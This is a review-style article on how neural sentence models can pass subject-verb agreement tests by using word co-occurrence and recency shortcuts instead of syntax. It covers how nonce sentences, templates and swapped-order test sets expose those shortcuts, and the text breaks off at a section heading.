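# Word co-occurrence shortcuts in neural sentence models, and how grammar-generated test sets expose them

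## Agreement tests and the problem of the right answer for the wrong reason

In the sentence *The players [hidden verb] the ball*, the missing verb has to be plural, such as *kick* rather than *kicks*. A neural network can predict a plural verb by identifying *players* as the subject and matching its number. It can also do so without grammar, because players are more likely than balls to do things, so *players* is probably the subject wherever it appears. *Representations of Syntax [MASK] Useful* (Lepori, Linzen and McCoy, 2020) uses this sentence to make that point, and the answer alone does not show which method the network used. This is a problem for research on sentence models, the neural networks that turn a sequence of words into a representation used to predict a word or a label, because researchers have used sentences like this one to test whether such models learn syntax from text.

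### Why agreement became the standard test

Subject-verb agreement is the rule that a verb takes the singular or plural form that matches its subject, as in *the kid plays* and *the kids play*. Applying this rule requires phrase structure, the grouping of words into constituents. *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes constituents as groups of words that can behave as single units. In *The boys by the red truck kick the ball*, the first six words form a constituent called a noun phrase, which *they* could replace. The head of the phrase, the noun that determines its number, is *boys*. The noun *truck* belongs to a smaller phrase inside the larger one and does not affect the form of the verb, even though it is the noun closest to the verb.

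No rule that only counts positions gives the same results. The subject is not always the nearest noun, as *truck* shows, and it is not always the first noun. In *The bankers knew the officer smiles*, an example from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018), the verb *smiles* agrees with *officer*. The distance between subject and verb also has no limit. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) extends *the girl thinks* to *the girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks*, where the verb stays singular even though the plural noun *friends* comes directly before it. A model that looks back over a fixed number of words will therefore fail on some sentences, however large the number.

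In these examples, *truck* and *friends* are attractors, nouns that stand between the subject and the verb and differ from the subject in number. Attractors lead people to make agreement errors too, as the psychologists Kathryn Bock and Carol Ann Miller showed in 1991.

Agreement is a practical test because there are only two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% on a balanced test set, and because items can be collected from ordinary text with little effort. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) drew about 1.35 million items from Wikipedia by searching for present-tense verbs and noting their number, which does not require anyone to identify the subject. Agreement also has theoretical appeal. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) say it has long been used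 as a probe because the rule has a simple symbolic form yet resists classic statistical methods. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles, puts agreement among the well-studied phenomena and lists as an open topic when and how language models fall back on superficial statistical patterns.

### The number prediction task

Linzen and colleagues proposed the number prediction task in 2016. A model receives a sentence with the verb hidden, or cut off before the verb, and must predict whether the verb is singular or plural. Researchers get the answer from the model in two ways.

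One way needs only a language model, a network trained to assign probabilities to the next word. The tester feeds in *The length of the forewings* and compares the probability of *is* with the probability of *are*. The model scores a point if

P(*is* | *The length of the forewings*) > P(*are* | *The length of the forewings*).

A language model learns to predict words without any specific training on agreement, so its handling of grammatical number comes from word prediction. Gulordava and colleagues tested networks trained this way.

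The alternative is to train the network as a classifier, with SINGULAR and PLURAL as its only outputs. Lepori and colleagues did this and hid the verb inside a complete sentence, because the tree-based networks in their comparison cannot do left-to-right prediction. In the 2016 study, the network also chose a label, but it saw only the part of the sentence before the verb. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, hid the verb in a complete sentence but compared the scores of two verb forms.

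These choices determine which wrong reasons a model can exploit. A complete sentence includes the words after the verb, which can reveal the verb's grammatical number: in *the boys are students*, the word *students* is as good a clue as *boys*. For this reason, Goldberg removed the items with *is* and *are* from two older test sets. Lepori and colleagues suspect that a classifier might similarly learn a spurious correlation between the number of the subject and that of the direct object. The form of the answer also matters. A language model choosing between *bark* and *barks* is given a particular verb, and its training text contains plenty about what barks. A classifier that isn't shown the verb can't use this information, but it can still exploit the fact that some nouns are subjects far more often than others.

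Much of the later work uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the point tested, one grammatical and one not. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) includes the pair *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim*. The model passes if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The pairing is necessary because probability also depends on sentence length and word frequency, so a short ungrammatical sentence can easily be more probable than a long grammatical one.

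Yao and colleagues use a stricter rule. They pair *The key to the cabinet* with *The keys to the cabinet*, and the model gets credit only if it prefers *is* after the first and *are* after the second. A model that always prefers the singular would score 50% if each item counted separately, but it scores zero under this rule. Their networks behaved this way early in training, when all of them were less than 2% accurate.

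Neither kind of pairing controls how the model finds the subject. Linzen, in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, gives the example *The dogs playing in the neighborhood park barks/bark*. Both versions contain the same three nouns, so a model can get the pair right by picking the one noun that can bark as the subject.

### Two heuristics that imitate syntax

The helpful fact about dogs is a lexical cue, which is information about a word's grammatical role that comes from the word itself rather than its position. A model that relies on such cues follows the co-occurrence heuristic. It selects the noun that usually appears with that kind of verb, or that usually serves as a subject, regardless of the sentence's structure.

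The recency heuristic makes the verb agree with the nearest noun before it, regardless of what the words mean. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, call this rule AGREE-RECENT and contrast it with the correct rule, AGREE-SUBJECT. The two rules predict different verb forms in *the dogs in the park bark*, but in most natural sentences the subject is also the most recent noun, so a learner gets little evidence about which rule is right.

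The two heuristics fail on different sentences. The last two examples below use nouns and verbs from Lepori and colleagues' grammar and apply to a model that receives the whole sentence with the verb hidden.

| Sentence | Correct number | Recency heuristic | Co-occurrence heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The players kick the ball | plural | plural | plural |
| The dogs in the neighbourhood bark | plural | singular (*neighbourhood*) | plural |
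| The fern hates the singers | singular | singular | plural (*singers*) |
| The fern near the teachers hates the cloud | singular | plural (*teachers*) | plural (*teachers*) |

Attractors alone are not enough to catch a model that follows co-occurrence. The attractor in the sentence about the dogs catches a model that follows recency, but a model that follows co-occurrence passes. Catching that model requires a noun that looks like a subject but is not one. The sentence about the fern and the singers is a fair test only if the model receives the object. If the sentence stops before the verb, *fern* is its only noun and either heuristic gives the right answer.

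Most sentences in natural text are easy. According to Linzen, 95% of subject-verb dependencies in the English Wikipedia have no attractor, so the nearest noun before the verb gives the right verb form. A model can therefore score well on a random sample of sentences without identifying the subject.

Researchers have misread scores for this reason before. In a case Linzen recounts from work on English questions, a recurrent network preferred *Is the little boy who is crying hurt?* to the ungrammatical *Is the little boy who crying is hurt?*. This looked like evidence that the network had learned which *is* moves to the front. Later work showed that a model using only the previous word has the same preference, because *who is* is much more frequent in English than *who crying*.

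### How the networks process a sentence

The three types of network that recur in this research all start by replacing each word with a vector, a list of numbers. Training adjusts the vectors so that words found in similar contexts get similar ones (Linzen and Baroni, 2020, *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*). This makes lexical cues easy to learn, since what a network learns about *teachers* as a subject carries over to *singers*.

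A recurrent network goes through the sentence from left to right and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, to represent everything so far. It computes each new state from the previous state and the next word. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a memory cell *c* and gates, which are vectors of values between 0 and 1. At word *t* the cell becomes

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ u_t,

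where *u* is the new content, the forget gate *f* fixes how much of the old content stays, the input gate *i* fixes how much of the new content enters, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If one entry of the cell encodes "plural subject", a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 will preserve it across any number of intervening words. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) adds a second pass from right to left, so that the words after a hidden verb count too.

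A tree-structured network combines words in the order set by a parse of the sentence, which in these studies is given to the network. For *the man eats pizza*, it might build one vector for *the man* and another for *eats pizza*, then combine the two. *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Tai, Socher and Manning, 2015) introduces one version for constituency trees, which group words into phrases, and one for dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. The constituency version has separate weights for the left and right parts of each phrase, so it can distinguish *cats climb trees* from *trees climb cats*. In the dependency version, the subject and object both attach to the verb, and the network adds their vectors. Because a sum is the same in either order, this model is order-blind, meaning that its output does not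 change when the subject and object swap places.

Transformers, the dominant type as of 2026, use a mechanism called attention instead of a running state. Each layer recomputes every word's vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors of other words, and the model learns in training how to set the weights. Some transformers use only the preceding words. Others, such as Google's BERT, use the words on both sides, which suits them to the hidden-verb form of the task. Transformers receive word order only as a position code attached to each word, so Goldberg expected them to do poorly on agreement, but he turned out to be wrong.

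### Sentences from a grammar, and the order of work

Sentences like the one about the fern and the teachers are rare in real text, so researchers generate them. One tool for this is a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), a set of rewriting rules with probabilities, from which sentences can be drawn at random. Each rule is an instruction to replace the symbol on the left of the arrow with the string on the right. For any one symbol, the probabilities of all its possible replacements must sum to 1, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Statistical Constituency Parsing*, set out. Three rules make a small language:

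- S → the N sees the N [1.0]
- N → dog [0.9]
- N → fern [0.1]

Starting from S, the grammar can produce *the dog sees the fern*. The probability of a sentence with a single parse is the product of the probabilities of the rules used, here 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. *The fern sees the dog* has the same probability, 1.0 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Dogs are nine times as common as ferns in this language, but a dog is no more likely to be the subject than the object, because the same symbol N fills both places and the choice in one has no effect on the other. Jurafsky and Martin count this independence among the weaknesses of PCFGs, since real English subjects and objects differ in kind, but a test without lexical cues needs it.

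To build an agreement test, the tester first lists the cues that could give away the answer and measures how much they reveal in ordinary sentences. The next step is to remove these cues, either by altering natural sentences until they are grammatical but meaningless, like Chomsky's "colorless green ideas", or by generating new sentences from a grammar. Finally, the tester calculates baseline scores, the accuracies that specified strategies without syntax would reach on the finished test set. These can be far above 50%. In the multilingual study by Gulordava and colleagues, a model limited to the last four words chose the right form in 91.5% of the original Russian items, compared with 96.1% for the full network, which leaves less than five points that could come from using earlier words.

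It makes sense to test the networks only after those figures are known. Researchers then still have to find the cause of each score. A network that scores at the guessing level may have learned a poor heuristic from its training text, or, if it cannot represent word order, it may have been unable to tell subject from object.

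## Measuring how much the words alone reveal about the subject

Three kinds of cue can reveal the answer in an agreement test. They usually point to the same noun in ordinary sentences, but how much of the sentence a model receives determines which cues it can use.

### Animacy, co-occurrence and the words after the verb

The most general cue is animacy. Nouns for people and animals tend to be subjects and nouns for things tend to be objects, so between *chef* and *onion*, *chef* is the better guess for the subject of almost any verb. A model can use this cue even when the verb is hidden, because it depends only on the nouns.

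Noun-verb co-occurrence is a more specific cue than animacy because it concerns which nouns go with a particular verb, and in which role. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the two cues conflict. Animacy favours a traveller over a map as the subject, but if the verb is *baffled*, the subject is almost certainly the map. Co-occurrence also helps when both nouns are inanimate. A camera may require a reboot, but a reboot is unlikely to require a camera. Unlike animacy, co-occurrence can't be used when the verb is hidden.

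A model that receives the complete sentence can also use the words after the verb. Lepori and colleagues suspected that whether the subject is singular or plural is correlated with whether the object is, which a tester can check by counting. If 40% of subjects and 40% of objects are plural and the two are unrelated, both nouns will be plural in 16% of clauses (0.4 × 0.4) and both singular in 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so they will match in 52%. If they match more often than that in the training text, the object's number is a clue to the verb's. A more general check is to train a classifier to predict the verb's number from only the words after it. If the classifier does better than always choosing the more common number, those words contain a cue.

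Linzen and colleagues ran a similar test on the words before the verb, training a network on only the nouns, in their original order. It predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time, compared with just over 99% for a network trained on all the words. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, however, the nouns-only network made errors in 46% of cases, or 40% if it also received pronouns and proper nouns. Because the nouns kept their order, these figures don't separate lexical cues from positional ones. A network that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would have got every attractor case wrong, so this one had learned something more, but it may have learned about the words themselves or simply to rely on the first noun in the sentence.

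### Guessing the subject from three words

To measure how much the words alone reveal, Mahowald and colleagues removed word order as well. They searched a grammatically annotated collection of English web text for verbs with one subject and one object, and reduced each clause to the verb and the two main nouns. They also removed endings that could reveal who did what, for example by putting verbs in the past tense, which in English is nearly always the same for singular and plural subjects. Participants saw the verb followed by the two nouns in random order and clicked on the noun they thought referred to the one performing the action. The instructions used *chewed bone dog* as an example, with *dog* as the answer because dogs chew bones.

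The main experiments had 484 participants, 395 in four English versions and 89 in a Russian one. The researchers excluded non-native speakers and people who seemed to be guessing, leaving 408. English speakers chose correctly about 89% of the time (88.0% to 89.7% across versions). Russian speakers scored 87%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The similarity is surprising because Russian has flexible word order and marks subjects and objects with case endings, which the researchers had removed.

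People did best when the subject was animate and the object was inanimate, and worst when the reverse was true. Clauses with two animate nouns were harder than clauses with two inanimate ones, probably because the roles can so often be swapped. For example, *Petrarch greets Laura* is as plausible as *Laura greets Petrarch*.

The researchers' counts can be used to estimate roughly how often animacy alone would identify the subject. Of 1,090 English items, 436 had a living subject and an inanimate object, 48 had the reverse, and 606 had two living or two inanimate nouns. Someone who picked the living noun, and tossed a coin when animacy didn't help, would be right in 436 + 303 = 739 cases, or 68%. People scored 89%. More than half of their advantage over pure guessing therefore came from cues more specific than animacy, presumably mostly their knowledge of what fits the verb. A test set that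 balances living and inanimate subjects but leaves the verbs unchanged would still contain much of the information that reveals the subject from the words alone.

Choosing the noun that performs the action differs slightly from finding the grammatical subject, so the researchers ran another English experiment in which people wrote a sentence by placing the words on either side of the verb. Accuracy for nouns was 86%, so the wording of the original question can't explain much of the result.

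To cover more languages, Mahowald and colleagues trained small neural networks to make the same choice in 30 languages from eight families. They represented each word by a vector of 300 numbers learned from Wikipedia. Each network received the joined vectors for the verb and the two nouns, with the nouns in random order, and predicted whether the first noun was the subject. Accuracy on new clauses ranged from 65% for one Chinese collection to 99% for a Hungarian one, with a median of 87%.

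Each vector represented a word as it appeared in the text, including its ending, so the networks had information that the human participants did not. The networks averaged 89% on languages with case endings and 82% on the others. Even in English, a present-tense verb like *requires* shows that the subject is singular, which identifies the subject if the other noun is plural. The 82% may therefore overstate what word meanings contribute, although a better network or more training data might have raised it.

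All these figures come from a restricted set of clauses. The English experiments initially excluded pronouns, because forms like *he* and *him* show which role the word plays, and this removed 85% of the clauses collected. When the researchers restored some pronouns in a later experiment, accuracy on those clauses was 92%, but it fell to 84% when they replaced forms like *me* with the pair *I/me*. For Russian, they estimated that people could identify the subject without word order about 98% of the time if pronouns and case endings were kept. They regard their main results as approximate lower bounds, because readers can normally also use modifiers and preceding sentences.

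Finding the subject in an agreement test can also be harder than choosing between two nouns. *The fern near the teachers hates the cloud* has three nouns, and longer sentences have more. The experiments don't show how often people could identify the subject from a larger set of shuffled words, or without the verb.

### Whether networks use the cues

A cue in text matters only if networks learn to use it. *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement* (Bernardy and Lappin, 2017) reports indirect evidence that they might. Bernardy and Lappin trained networks on about 24 million examples from Wikipedia to predict whether a verb was singular or plural from the words before it, and varied the size of the vocabulary. In the smallest version, they kept only the 100 most common words and replaced every other word with a grammatical label, such as one for plural nouns.

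The labels lowered accuracy for both an LSTM and a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words through a series of filters. Bernardy and Lappin had expected the labels to help, because they show the information that agreement depends on and omit most irrelevant information. Raising the vocabulary to 100,000 words generally improved the LSTM but had mixed results for the convolutional network. Bernardy and Lappin concluded that networks learn syntactic patterns better from rich word representations, possibly because word meaning provides cues.

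Gulordava and colleagues took this as a sign that networks may rely on such cues. That is plausible, but word vectors also contain grammatical information that a part-of-speech label omits, for example that *claim* often introduces a clause with its own subject. This information could help a network use sentence structure to find the subject. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but it does limit the first. The classifiers didn't receive the verb whose number they had to predict, so they couldn't have used its fit with the subject.

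In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) looked for more direct evidence inside BERT using probes, which are small classifiers trained on the vectors that a network computes. BERT starts with a vector for each word that is the same in every sentence, and each layer adds information from the context. The researchers trained one probe on these initial vectors and one on the vectors from each layer. They trained each probe to distinguish subject nouns from object nouns, using 864 examples of each.

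They called a noun prototypical if the probe on the fixed vectors assigned it the role it actually had in the sentence. Both nouns would normally be prototypical in *The chef chopped the onion*, and neither would be in *The onion chopped the chef*. For prototypical nouns, the probes were accurate at every layer. For the other nouns, the early layers mostly reflected the role the word usually has, and the probes became accurate only after the middle layers. The researchers found a similar pattern in GPT-2, which uses only the preceding words.

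Atypical nouns are defined as those that the fixed vectors put in the wrong role, so a probe on the lowest layers was bound to do badly on them. The new finding is that later layers correct the error, so BERT's representation of a noun does come to depend on context when the word itself is misleading. The useful context could still be the other words in the sentence rather than their order, so the researchers then tested sentences with subject and object swapped.

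Most nouns in ordinary text are typical of their grammatical role. If the researchers had averaged over all nouns, accuracy would have been high at every layer, and BERT would have seemed to represent grammatical roles correctly from the first layer.

### From the strength of a cue to a test score

The same problem affects agreement scores, and some arithmetic shows how serious it can be. The following figures are an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose that an order-blind model, which cannot tell whether a noun comes before or after the verb, receives sentences with one subject and one object. If both nouns have the same number, the model will get the verb's number right whichever noun it follows. If they differ, it has to choose the right noun, and suppose that it does this 89% of the time, like the English speakers in the experiment. With equal-number nouns in half of the sentences,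 its score is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.89 = 0.945, or 94.5%.

More generally, if *e* is the share of sentences in which the nouns have the same number and *w* is the accuracy of identifying the subject from the words alone in the other sentences, the score is *e* + (1 − *e*) × *w*. The next table gives the score for different values of *e*, with *w* set to either the 89% that people reached or the 68% that animacy alone would give.

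| Sentences with nouns of equal number | Score if *w* = 68% (animacy only) | Score if *w* = 89% (all word cues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 89.0% |
| 25% | 76.0% | 91.8% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 94.5% |
| 75% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 90% | 96.8% | 98.9% |

The right-hand column is the right comparison for a model that sees the verb, as the people did. For a classifier that doesn't see the verb, 89% is probably too high and 68% too low, because animacy doesn't fully capture how often different nouns are subjects. Companies, for example, are inanimate but often buy and sell things.

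In natural text, *e* is likely to be above one half. In the corpus that Linzen and colleagues used, 32% of subjects were plural. If 32% of objects were also plural, independently of the subject, the two nouns would match in number in 0.32² + 0.68² = 56% of sentences, and the order-blind model would score 95.2% with *w* at 89%. The score would be higher still if subject and object number were positively correlated, or if some sentences had only one noun, since the model could not mistake another noun for the subject.

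A model that uses syntax and a model with no access to word order could therefore both be expected to score in the nineties on natural sentences. Under the assumptions of the first calculation, the order-blind model makes 55 errors in 1,000 sentences, all where the nouns differ in number and the words alone suggest the wrong one as the subject. Another model might identify subjects by their position and make 55 errors scattered at random. Only about three of these would fall among the 55 sentences that the first model got wrong, so the second model would get nearly all of those sentences right despite having the same overall accuracy.

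Leaving out sentences whose nouns have the same grammatical number makes the test stricter, but the order-blind model only drops from 94.5% to 89%, which still looks like a good score for a network that has learned syntax imperfectly. To expose the model, the tester has to reduce *w* by choosing or building sentences in which the words no longer favour the right noun.

Mahowald and colleagues estimate that the words alone are not enough to identify the subject in roughly 10 to 15% of clauses. The share with some real uncertainty may be larger, because people who guess between two plausible subjects are right half the time. In the four English versions of the experiment, accuracy was 80% or lower for between 15% and 21% of the clauses, and most people chose the wrong noun in about 5%. Grammar matters most in these clauses, but they have little effect on average accuracy.

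In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on text in which they had shuffled the words of every sentence. They then trained it further on individual language tasks, such as recognising paraphrases, with sentences in their normal order. Its accuracy was on average only 3.3 points below that of a model trained on normal text throughout. The second stage could have taught the model about word order, but on several tasks models still scored above 80% when the researchers shuffled the sentences in that stage too.

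Subject-verb agreement gave a very different result. Without training the models further, the researchers compared the probabilities they gave to the singular and plural verb forms in Wikipedia sentences with other nouns between subject and verb. They balanced the answers so that guessing would score 50%. The model trained on normal text chose the right form in 91% of cases, and the model trained on shuffled sentences in 59%. A model trained on words drawn at random, with no co-occurrence to learn from, averaged 65% and varied widely between training runs, so the 59% doesn't measure how much the words reveal. It does show that a model can come within a few points of normal performance on a broad set of language tasks and still do little better than guessing when it has to match a verb to a distant subject.

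## Choosing how to take the word cues away

The oldest way to make an agreement test harder is to keep only natural sentences that contain attractors. This defeats the recency heuristic but leaves the word cues in place. To remove those cues, researchers have replaced or rearranged the words of natural sentences, or generated new sentences from a restricted vocabulary. Each method gives up some naturalness or control.

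### Natural sentences with attractors

Linzen and colleagues set aside about 1.21 million of their Wikipedia items for testing, to have enough examples of rare constructions. They used a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, to locate the subject and the nouns between it and the verb. To measure the effect of several attractors, they kept only sentences in which the intervening nouns were all singular or all plural. This rule allows *The roses in the vase by the door are red*, which has two singular attractors, but excludes *The roses in the vase by the chairs are red*, because the noun nearest the verb, *chairs*, is plural like the subject, and agreeing with it would also produce the right verb form.

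Their LSTM classifier made errors on only 0.83% of all test items. The error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects when the last intervening noun was an attractor, and to 17.6% for sentences with four attractors. With a single attractor, it was 3.2% if there was no relative clause and 9.9% if a word like *that* introduced one. It was 25% when the relative clause had no such word, as in *The landmarks this article lists here are*. The network had learned more than to match the verb to the most recent noun, but it depended heavily on small grammatical words to find where a clause begins.

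To see how much the verb's meaning would help, Linzen and colleagues trained a second network that also received the verb in its singular form. In *People from the capital often eat pizza*, for example, it could use the fact that only people eat. Its error rate was 0.80%, compared with 0.83% for the first network. This improvement was statistically significant but tiny, which doesn't show that the cue is weak, because most test items had no attractor and the first network was already right on nearly all of them.

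Language models did much worse at the time. The small one that Linzen and colleagues trained did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, and a far larger model from Google made errors in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement. About two years later, Gulordava and colleagues overturned that conclusion with a carefully tuned LSTM language model. On sentences from the same collection, it did far better than Google's model and almost as well as the 2016 classifier. But they still couldn't tell from these sentences whether the model found the subject by its position or by its meaning.

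### Random words in real sentences

Gulordava and colleagues illustrated the problem with *dogs in the neighbourhood often bark*, where the verb itself suggests the subject. Their solution was a procedure for making nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued in 1957 that such sentences are possible, giving the example *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*. Fernando Pereira in 2000 and Tomas Mikolov in 2012 then showed that simple language models give this sentence a much higher probability than a shuffled version of it.

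They searched treebanks, which are collections of sentences with grammatical annotation, in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian for constructions in which two words agree in number with at least three other words between them. They kept a construction only if the two words agreed in every instance and the treebank had at least ten singular and ten plural examples. For each sentence they made nine nonce versions, replacing every noun, verb, adjective, adverb, proper noun and numeral with a random word of the same category and grammatical features, and leaving words like *the* and *for* unchanged. They excluded replacement words that belonged to another category more than 10% of the time, because many English forms, such as *walks*, can be a plural noun or a singular verb.

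The sentence *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. After *and*, the network has to assign a higher probability to *finds* than to *find*.

The table shows percentage accuracy, first on the original sentences and then on the nonce ones. The simplest of the three models predicts each word from counts of sequences of up to five words.

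| Language | Source sentences | Sequence counts | LSTM, last four words only | Full LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 63.9 / 52.8 | 81.8 / 78.0 | 92.1 / 85.5 |
| English | 41 | 63.4 / 43.4 | 70.2 / 58.2 | 81.0 / 74.1 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 72.1 / 61.7 | 90.9 / 77.5 | 94.7 / 80.8 |
| Russian | 442 | 73.5 / 56.8 | 91.5 / 85.7 | 96.1 / 88.8 |

On nonce sentences, the counts did about as well as always choosing the verb form that is more frequent in the training text. In Hebrew, that rule alone gives 63.1% accuracy, so the LSTM's 80.8% is less impressive than it would be against a 50% baseline. The full LSTM still beat both simpler models in every language, on both nonce and real sentences. Gulordava and colleagues tentatively concluded that networks trained only to predict words can build abstract grammatical representations.

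The English averages combine two opposite changes. When an embedded clause separated subject and verb, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7%. When the agreement was between two verbs joined by a conjunction, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.5%, apparently because some of the original sentences were ambiguous. In *if you have any questions or need/needs*, for instance, *needs* can also be a noun. Judging from the averages, only about 25 of the 41 English sentences were of the subject-verb kind. In Hebrew, accuracy on this kind fell by a similar amount, from 86.7% to 65.7%, while in Italian it hardly changed. The researchers describe the overall loss as moderate, which is accurate for the average but not for the subject-verb results in English and Hebrew.

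People also do worse on nonce sentences, so a network's loss of accuracy on them doesn't prove that it relied on word cues. Gulordava and colleagues showed all the Italian items to native speakers, who read each sentence up to the missing word and chose between the singular and plural forms. The speakers' accuracy fell 6.1 points, from 94.5% on the originals to 88.4% on the nonce versions, while the LSTM's fell 6.6 points. Some nonce sentences are harder to parse. In *orto di regolamenti davvero pedonale/i* ("truly pedestrian orchard of rules"), both the speakers and the model made the adjective agree with *regolamenti* ("rules"), although the adjective in the source sentence described the first noun.

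Random replacement can also make a sentence ungrammatical, as in *It stays the shuttle*, which gives an object to a verb that doesn't take one. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) describes a stricter procedure, in which a word can replace another only if it occurs in the same syntactic context elsewhere in the treebank. In a small evaluation, raters judged up to 87% of these sentences grammatical, compared with at most 38% of those made by the older method. Ungrammatical sentences are a serious weakness in the 2018 test sets, but the sets are still usable because an agreement item needs only one clearly correct verb form, and the Italian speakers usually found it.

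Chance can also reintroduce an unintended imbalance. For *Vyākarana* (2021), a benchmark for Indian languages, the researchers found that unrestricted replacement could give the Hindi sentences too many words of one grammatical gender, so they also controlled gender. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) avoids random drawing by combining each of 200 nouns with each of 336 verbs in 56 sentence frames.

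### Templates with plausible words

Marvin and Linzen wanted to control sentence structure without resorting to nonsense sentences. They wrote templates, each a short list of slots with a few words allowed in each slot, and generated every combination, about 350,000 sentence pairs in total. Their simplest template consists of *the*, a noun such as *author* or *pilot*, and a verb such as *laughs*. They wrote separate templates for living and inanimate subjects to avoid sentences like *the apple laughs*, which breaks a selectional restriction, a limit on what a verb's subject or object can mean.

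The templates for living subjects remove most of the word cues as a side effect. In *The author next to the security guards smiles*, both nouns refer to people and either could smile. The other templates leave more cues in place. Their word lists allow *The movies from the security guard are new*, where animacy suggests that the guard is the subject and the predicate, if anything, suggests the movies. A tester would need separate baseline scores for the two groups of templates.

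The gain in control comes from using every combination of singular and plural nouns. An LSTM language model scored 94% on simple sentences but only 57% when a prepositional phrase came between subject and verb, where people scored 85%. The results for the separate combinations rule out guessing and show that the model mostly matched the verb to the nearest noun. Its accuracy was at least 84% when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, 33% for sentences like *The authors next to the security guard smile*, and 8% when the subject was singular and the guards were plural.

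Gulordava and colleagues had reported 74% on English nonce sentences for a model trained on the same text with similar settings. Marvin and Linzen think their sentences were probably syntactically harder than those in a small treebank, which seems likely. If so, a sentence's structure can matter more than whether it makes sense, and nonce sentences have only the structures found in the treebank.

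With a short word list, a few odd words can affect the result. On simple sentences, the same LSTM was right every time with *is* and *are* but only 60% of the time with *swims*. With a larger vocabulary, one badly learned verb would count for less.

### The same words in a different order

If two test items contain exactly the same words but have different answers, an order-blind model must get one of them wrong. It scores 50% on the pair however strong the word cues are, so the words don't need to be neutral.

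Papadimitriou and colleagues applied this principle to BERT. They searched a treebank for clauses whose subject and object were both nouns and swapped the two, turning sentences like *The chef chopped the onion* into *The onion chopped the chef*. In BERT's higher layers, their subject-object probes were highly accurate on both versions, so a noun's vector changed with its role even when the other words stayed the same. GPT-2 gave similar results.

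A probe might have managed this just by using the fact that subjects come early in a sentence and objects late. To test that, the researchers trained and tested probes on sentences whose words they had shuffled, moving each word at most two places. This shuffling preserves rough position, but accuracy fell close to chance for nouns in roles that are unusual for them.

The swapped sentences can't be used directly to test agreement. Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped only nouns of the same number so that the verb would stay correct. This means the swap would never change the answer to a number prediction task. For such a task, the nouns have to differ in number and the verb has to change with them, so *The chef chops the onions* would become *The onions chop the chef*.

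Automatic swapping also produces sentences of uneven quality. *A hand raises her girl* works as intended, but another swap in the researchers' random sample splits the title *Assistant Professor* and leaves *Professor interviewed Assistant Wikinews*. The swapped sentence *His painting perfectly combines art and Chinese calligraphy* is about as plausible as the original, so the word cues don't clearly favour the wrong noun. An order-blind model still scores 50% over a complete set of pairs, but not every swapped sentence is hard.

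In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined how four large language models represent whole sentences. Who did what to whom affected these representations less than it affects people's, and the researchers found little sign of this information in any subset of the models' hidden units. Some attention heads, the components that control which words exchange information, did capture it reliably. This is compatible with the BERT result, because a model can record a noun's role correctly without that role much affecting how it represents the whole sentence.

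Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, applied the same principle to inference, where a model receives two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first sentence is *The woman is more cheerful than the man*, an identical second sentence follows from it, while *The man is more cheerful than the woman* contradicts it. Both second sentences contain the same words.

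InferSent, a BiLSTM-based model that was then among the best for representing sentences, scored 84.8% on the standard inference test and 50.4% on these comparisons. When both sentences had the same words, it usually classified the second as following from the first. The cause was its training data, in which contradictions made up a third of all pairs but only 8.5% of the thousand pairs with the most words in common, so word overlap had been a good guide to the answer.

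The researchers then retrained InferSent from scratch with 40,000 comparison pairs added to the original 550,000. Its accuracy rose above 99% on new comparisons and stayed at 85% on the standard test. The network's design allowed it to use word order, but the original training data had rarely required it to. However, the new comparisons followed the same few patterns as the added pairs, so the result doesn't show that InferSent had learned to use word order in other kinds of sentence.

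Researchers still use the approach to test agreement. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tests knowledge of rare words by exchanging them between matched sentences. One exchange can break two rules, for example when a noun no longer fits either its determiner or its verb. The researchers therefore usually cut the sentence off after the last word that shows the agreement being tested.

### Nouns that suit every role

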